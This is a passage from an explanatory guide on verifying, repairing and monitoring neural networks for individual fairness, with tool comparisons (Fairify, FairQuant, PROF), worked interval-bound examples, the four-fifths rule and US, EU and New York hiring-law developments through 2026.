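For each block, Fairify returns a discriminatory pair, a proof that none exists, or "unknown". One pair shows that the network is unfair, but proving the whole network fair requires a proof for every block. Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks and report that an ordinary solver could not verify them in days, while Fairify settled most questions within an hour. A developer can also check a narrower group, such as salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week.

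#### Allowing small differences

Fairify can check a stricter requirement than the flip test, one in which twins must get the same decision even if they also differ slightly in an unprotected attribute, such as by five years of age. This is too strict when applied to every possible person. If people who work 40 and 41 hours must get the same decision, and so must those who work 41 and 42, and so on, then working hours can't affect anyone's decision. The requirement is more sensible as a way to compare particular people with others who are similar to them.

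#### Proving part of the input space

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, report that Fairify could verify only networks with up to about 100 neurons in their tests. Their tool uses ranges instead of exact solving. For each block of inputs, it calculates a range that contains every score a woman in the block could get, and another for men. If both ranges lie on the same side of the cut-off, every pair of twins in the block gets the same decision. If not, the tool splits the block and tries again.

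Their example is a network that makes hiring decisions from an interview score of 1 to 5, sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience. This allows 30 pairs of twins. The tool's first attempt, on all 30, is inconclusive. It then proves the network fair for the 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, and later for the 6 pairs with a score of 3, which makes 60% of the pairs. It can't verify all the rest, because a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets a positive decision and her male twin doesn't.

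A partial proof like this is more informative than "unknown", and FairQuant often finished in seconds where Fairify ran for 30 minutes without a useful result. But the 60% is a share of possible records, and real applicants may be concentrated in the other 40%. A developer can check how many recent applicants fall inside the verified blocks.

#### Why robustness proofs don't transfer

Several established tools prove that a network resists adversarial examples by taking one record and proving that every input near it gets the same answer. To cover all applicants at once, such a tool would have to prove that everyone gets the same decision, which is false for any useful network. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) also rejects these local proofs as insufficient. Like PyFair, it encodes two copies of the network, but as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which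 some variables must be whole numbers. If it finds a pair of records that violates fairness, it then measures how serious the violation is. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead builds the guarantee into training.

#### What a timeout means

Solvers can take so long that researchers usually set a time limit, often 30 minutes. When a solver reaches the limit, it has neither found a discriminatory pair nor proved that none exists. Huang and colleagues showed how little a timeout reveals by creating five networks that were certain to be fair. They took networks trained on the German Credit data and set all the weights from the protected input to zero, so that it could not affect any decision. PyFair timed out on three of the five. It verified the other two, one in 40 seconds and the other in 1,798 seconds, two seconds under the limit.

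Verification can also time out on an unfair network. PyFair took 11.4 hours to find an unfair pair of inputs in one of the original German Credit networks, so a 30-minute limit would have missed it. A report should therefore list a timeout as inconclusive and state the time limit.

A search that finds no pair also proves nothing if it covered only some of the inputs. On another German Credit network, Huang and colleagues ran a simpler version of their search from 1,500 starting records and found no pair, but Fairify found one.

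A completed proof applies only to the mathematical description given to the solver. The running program rounds its numbers, which could change a decision very close to the cut-off. The description also has to include rules about valid records, such as that everyone has exactly one occupation. Otherwise the solver may return a pair of people who could not exist.

### Repair with a guarantee

Most verifiers only report that a network is unfair, and the developer then has to repair it and verify it again. PROF, a tool by Ma, Xuan and colleagues, combines verification and repair. It changes the network until it can prove that the network passes the flip test for a chosen set of people.

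#### Interval bounds on a tiny network

PROF relies on interval bounds, which are ranges certain to contain each neuron's value. The paper's example has two inputs. The first, x₁, is protected and runs from 0 to 8, and the second, x₂, may vary between −1 and 1. There are two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

The network gives a positive decision if y is at least 0. For the record (4, 0), both hidden neurons equal 4 and y is 0.2. For (8, 1), they equal 14 and 2, and y is −0.6. The two records get different decisions, so the network is unfair in this range.

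We compute the bounds one layer at a time. Both x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂ lie between 0 − 6 = −6 and 8 + 6 = 14. After the ReLU, each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 14. The output is therefore at most 1 and at least 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8.

The true minimum is −0.6. The bound is too low because it is calculated as if both hidden neurons could reach 14 together, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. A check that uses such a bound never misses a discriminatory pair, but it can flag a fair network as unfair.

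#### Changing the last layer

PROF first adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent to narrow the intervals for each person's possible twins. It also keeps the ordinary loss low on a few hundred training records to preserve accuracy. This step usually reduces unfairness but does not prove that the network is fair.

The second step changes only the last layer. A solver looks for the smallest change to its weights and constant term that puts each chosen person's whole range of outputs either at or above zero or below it. In the tiny network, the lower bound must rise from −1.8 to 0. Changing both weights from −0.1 to about −0.036 does this, because 1 − 0.036 × 28 is roughly 0. Every record in the range then gets a positive decision.

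PROF can make a smaller change by using bounds that remember how the neurons depend on the inputs. In the example, these are

h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2

h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2

When the program adds h₁ and h₂, x₂ cancels out, so the sum is at most 1.4 × 8 + 8.4 = 19.6 instead of 28. Weights of about −0.051 are then enough. Smaller changes are better because every change to the last layer also affects people outside the chosen set.

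#### Results and the scope of the guarantee

Ma, Xuan and colleagues applied PROF to networks for Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing, with 100 randomly chosen training records as the repair set. They compared it with CARE, with further training on copies of records with the protected attribute flipped, and with GRFT, which adjusts a network to bring the outputs of twins closer together. The averages over nine combinations of dataset and attribute were:

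| Repair | Failure rate, full datasets | Failure rate, random records | Accuracy lost, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.56% | 4.79% | – |
| Flipped copies | 4.13% | 1.90% | 1.81 |
| CARE | 4.54% | 3.49% | 2.37 |
| GRFT | 3.02% | 1.31% | 3.32 |
| PROF | 0.43% | 0.33% | 2.27 |

On the full datasets, PROF reduced the failure rate by 95.93%, compared with 71.44% for GRFT, the best of the other methods. Much of this lead comes from a single case, age in the COMPAS data, where the rate fell from 44.86% to 0.49% with PROF but only to 19.91% with GRFT. Without that case, the reductions would be about 93% for PROF and 85% for GRFT. For race in the Adult data, GRFT did better, with a rate of 0.64% against PROF's 1.48%.

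GRFT looked less effective when gradient tools were used to search the repaired networks. After repair with GRFT, ADF still found 63% as many discriminatory inputs as before, compared with 6% after PROF. After some repairs on German Credit, the search tools found more discriminatory inputs than before. A developer should therefore run a new search after any repair, as well as measuring the failure rate on a sample.

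PROF's proof covers only the 100 people in the repair set and every version of them that differs in the protected attribute. If the developer allows small differences in another attribute, the proof covers those versions too. All 100 passed in every experiment. For everyone else, the low failure rates are measured rather than proven. After the repair for sex, about 390 of the 48,842 people in the Adult data (0.79%) still failed. The developer could put real applicants in the repair set, but the proof would not cover later applicants.

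The method took 18 seconds on average. The number of integer variables in the solver's problem depends on the size of the repair set, not the size of the network, which should help with larger networks. But the experiments used the small tabular networks from Fairify and FairQuant, so there is no direct evidence yet for large ones.

### A simpler way to pass every flip test

A developer can make a network pass every flip test without a solver, either by deleting the protected column and retraining or by entering the same value in that column for everyone when the network is in use. The second option needs no retraining, but it may reduce accuracy and change the gaps between groups, so the developer has to measure both again.

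The loss of accuracy can be small. In the experiment by Yurochkin and colleagues, deleting the sex and race columns and the direction that best predicted sex meant that each person's decision stayed the same whichever sex and race were recorded. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.2 points. SenSR lowered it by four points, and 1.6% of people still received decisions that depended on these entries.

Verifying a whole network is therefore most useful to an auditor who has to judge a network that someone else controls. A developer who can change the inputs needs it less, unless the protected attribute has a legitimate use for some people and must not affect others. Neither a proof nor a fixed input removes proxies for the protected attribute. In the same experiment, changing "husband" to "wife" still changed the decision for 13.2% of people after the deletion.

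## Deciding on release and monitoring the model in use

Someone other than the developer should decide whether to release a network, because a developer who has spent months on it has reasons to want it released. That person needs a written record of the tests, including the ones that went badly. After release, the organisation has to keep testing, because a network can become unfair without any change to its weights.

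### The review record

The table lists what a reviewer should ask for and gives example entries for a hypothetical network that scores loan applicants and takes their age as an input.

| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Criterion and reason | Equal opportunity for under-30s and older applicants, because repayment is well recorded and the main harm is refusing good payers. Before testing, the lender set a limit of 5 points on the gap. |
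| Group results | The network approves 78% of 1,200 good payers under 30 and 81% of 2,000 older ones. The gap is 3.0 points, plus or minus 2.9. |
| Flip test on a random sample | 12 of 3,000 recent applicants fail on age, or 0.4% (95% interval 0.2% to 0.7%). |
| Gradient search | 1,000 seeds, half of them under 30, with up to ten steps each. |
| Pairs found and checked | 640 pairs. Two people checked 60 of them, chosen at random, and judged that 41 describe possible applicants. |
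| Mitigation tried | Ordinary training, reweighing, exponentiated gradient, and a version without the age column. The lender chose reweighing. |
| Left unproved | A verifier ran out of time on 6 of 40 blocks of inputs, which contain 8% of recent applicants. The lender has no data on race, so it did not test for racial bias. |

This record does not show that the network meets the lender's own limit, because the true gap could be as large as 5.9 points. The lender could cut the margin to roughly 2 points by testing about twice as many people. The reviewer should take the failure rate from the random sample, not from the 640 pairs.

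The reviewer should also ask why the network takes age as an input, because a network without that input would pass every flip test on age. A good answer might be that the version without the age column approved fewer young people who would have repaid. To check this, the reviewer needs the group results for every version the developer trained, not only the chosen one.

It helps to run the same measurements on the procedure the network would replace. If loan officers' approval rate for good payers is currently 10 percentage points lower among the young, rejecting the network because of a 5-point gap would leave young applicants worse off.

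### The four-fifths rule

For US hiring tools, the record will usually include an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Suppose a network recommends 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants. The ratio is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70, which is below the threshold. To reach 0.80, the network would have to recommend at least 24% of female applicants.

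The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, also considers whether chance could explain the difference. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use this test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. With 100 men and 100 women, rates of 30% and 21% give a z of 1.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 of each and the same rates, z is 2.1, so the difference is significant.

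A ratio below 0.80 with a significant z shows that the groups' selection rates clearly differ. This gives the EEOC a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the network is inaccurate, that it uses sex, or that the employer broke the law. The women may have had less relevant experience, or the network may have underrated them, and selection rates cannot show which.

Passing doesn't show much either. An employer with 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 30% and 25.5% passes with a ratio of 0.85, although chance can't explain the gap. The ratio is also a poor guide to the size of the gap when rates are very low or very high. Rates of 2% and 1.5% fail with a gap of half a percentage point, while rates of 90% and 73% pass with a gap of 17 points.

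### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that excludes more of one group without sufficient justification. For example, a warehouse that requires every worker to lift 40 kilograms excludes more women. Under the traditional approach, the requirement is lawful if the job involves such lifting and no equally good alternative would exclude fewer women.

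The flip test is a check for something close to disparate treatment, and the four-fifths rule is a check for disparate impact, so a developer can reduce one problem and create the other. For example, separate thresholds for men and women can narrow the gap in approval rates, but they hold each sex to a different standard. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has expressly forbidden different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

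Methods that use the protected attribute only in training, such as reweighing, are probably easier to defend because every applicant faces the same rule. The Supreme Court made a related distinction in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates would have been promoted. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

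### The law at the end of 2026

#### European Union

The EU's AI Act treats systems that select job applicants as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the Act also treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training and test data for bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For systems built into products such as lifts or toys, the date is 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

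The amendments also address a legal obstacle to testing. EU data protection law generally forbids processing data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation, so developers could have trouble legally obtaining the data they need to test for racial bias. The new Article 4a permits such processing to detect and correct bias, but only where it is strictly necessary. The law firm DLA Piper explains that developers must be unable to do this effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the permission also covers developers and users of systems that are not high-risk, under strict safeguards. Sex and age are not specially protected categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

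#### New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only unequal selection by race and sex. They don't cover age or disability, or include a flip test. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and still comply.

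In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

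Published audits are rare. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every audit made public up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them, so a company without a published audit may still use such a tool.

#### US federal policy

In 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The office argues that disparate-impact liability should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

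Knappenberger writes that, until now, the applicant in these cases has had to show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The Justice Department would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job, which would make it much easier for employers to show a business purpose.

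Former leaders of the EEOC and other agencies dispute the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the two kinds of liability as compatible, and that the Justice Department relies on an opinion in *Ricci* that only one justice signed. They have a strong point about the present law, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a Justice Department opinion can't repeal a statute or stop applicants from suing.

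The EEOC has nevertheless begun to dismantle its own rules:

- On 30 June 2026, it announced that it had withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on these guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). This makes group thresholds riskier still.
- It plans to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports a target of November 2026 for the final decision and January 2027 for it to take effect. The EEOC has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but does not appear to have issued a final rule.
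- In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers. The commission approved this by 2 votes to 1 in December, as Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, reports.

An employer that stops measuring gaps because of these changes takes a risk, since applicants can still sue and a later administration may reverse the policy. A record of the alternatives the developer tried would also help in court, where the existence of a less discriminatory alternative can decide the case.

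#### Mobley v. Workday

The claims in the best-known lawsuit over hiring software are still allegations. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that companies using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Other applicants have since joined the case.

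The court has decided only which claims can proceed, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated. Dunham reports a ruling that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it screens applicants for its clients. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims about disability discrimination and California employment law. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law.

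The applicants can't show a disparity between groups from one person's rejections, however many there are. They need selection rates by group for particular jobs, and Workday and its clients hold that data.

### Hiring tools that pass in aggregate

Bommasani and colleagues obtained this kind of data from another vendor, pymetrics. The data covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The classifier recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and employers usually reject the rest.

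Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. After a correction for the number of tests, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants, and 47 of 883 failed it for Asian applicants. The failing positions were popular, and received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the classifiers had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

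An invented example shows how a total can hide such a failure:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio of lower to higher rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 102 of 200 | 0.93 |

A favourable rate in the warehouse doesn't help someone who applies for the finance job. The official guidance for Local Law 144 appears to tell auditors to merge data from several employers, so an audit can meet the city's requirements and still miss this problem.

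The vendor tries to remove bias from every classifier before release. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven classifiers and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Some classifiers still produced large gaps among real applicants, and the researchers do not yet know why, according to Stanford University (2026). A job's applicants may differ from the people whose data the vendor used to check the classifier, but nobody has tested this explanation.

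The study has important limits. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't say whether the gaps were justified or whether a fairer classifier would have worked as well. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The results also come from one vendor with an unusual kind of test, so they may not apply to software that reads résumés.

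#### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that group statistics don't measure. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the four decisions were independent, only about 3% of these applicants would be rejected every time (0.418⁴). In the study's own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, repeated rejections were also more common than expected by chance.

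The vendor pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so similar classifiers score the same results repeatedly. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 classifiers, each applicant was acceptable to at least 52 classifiers. But applicants needed about 25 applications to reduce the risk that all would be rejected to 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A reviewer at one company can't see this pattern, but can ask the vendor how many other employers use the same classifier.

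### Networks that move to new hospitals

A network can also stop being fair when it is used in a new place. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. The networks used demographic shortcuts, and methods such as Group DRO and adversarial training narrowed the gaps between groups on data from the original source. But the networks that were fairest on X-rays from the original hospital were often not the fairest on X-rays from other hospitals.

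A change in the patients can create a gap between men and women in the share of cases a network detects, even if the network stays the same. Suppose a network detects 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones, whatever the patient's sex. At the first hospital, 80% of sick men and 80% of sick women have advanced disease, so the network detects 88% of cases in both groups. At the second, 80% of sick men but only 40% of sick women have advanced disease, perhaps because the hospital screens women earlier. The network still detects 88% of the men's cases but only 74% of the women's, a gap of 14 points.

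Yang and colleagues found that the networks whose inner layers encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. A developer can use this finding to choose between versions that look equally fair on the original data. It also makes it more worrying that Deng and colleagues found sex information inside networks trained with Group DRO, because such information can be harmless in one population and harmful in another. The pattern does not always hold, so a hospital still needs to test the network on its own patients before relying on it. In later work on celebrity photographs, Jo and colleagues saw a similar failure when the people in the smallest group changed.

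### What to monitor and how often

Some measurements are available immediately, while others take years. For example, a lender knows each week whom the network approved, but may not know for two years who repaid. It should therefore monitor approval rates, the mix of applicants and the flip-test failure rate from the start, and add error rates as repayment outcomes arrive. To learn whether the applicants it would normally refuse would repay, it would have to approve a small random share of them.

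The right interval between checks depends on the number of applicants. Suppose one group's selection rate is 30%, and the organisation wants an 80% chance of noticing if another group's rate is only 24%, the four-fifths limit. The number of people it needs from each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06² ≈ 855

If 100 people from the smaller group apply each week, the organisation can run a useful check about every nine weeks. With 20 a week, it has to wait ten months. It can check sooner by combining results from positions that use the same network and cut-off, but combining results from different networks could hide a gap, as it did at pymetrics.

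Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If a fair network has a 5% chance of failing each monthly check, the chance of at least one failure in two years is 71%. A sensible compromise is to look at the data after one failure and start a full investigation after two in a row. If each check uses different applicants, this rule gives a fair network at most a 6% chance of triggering an investigation in two years. An extreme result should lead to a full investigation immediately.

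The flip test takes almost no computing time, so an organisation can run it on several thousand recent applicants every month. In the invented lender's record, 12 of 3,000 applicants failed the test at release. If 15 failed in a later sample of the same size, the rise could easily be due to chance. A count of 30 would be hard to explain that way and should trigger a new gradient search, seeded with recent applicants.

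Other events should trigger a search without waiting for the statistics:

- The team retrains the network. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, ordinary further training removed most of the benefit of earlier corrections.
- Someone changes the cut-off, the input columns or their codes, or the instructions given to a language model.
- The organisation starts to use the network for a new job, region or hospital, or the mix of applicants shifts noticeably.
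- A complaint leads to a confirmed discriminatory pair.

The record should name a person who can suspend the network and should describe the procedure staff will use during a suspension. Otherwise, staff may keep using a network they know to be unfair because they have no other way to process applications.

The team should also save every confirmed pair and run them through each new version of the model, which takes seconds. If a version fails on an old pair, a known fault has returned. The team should still run a new search on a version that passes every saved pair.
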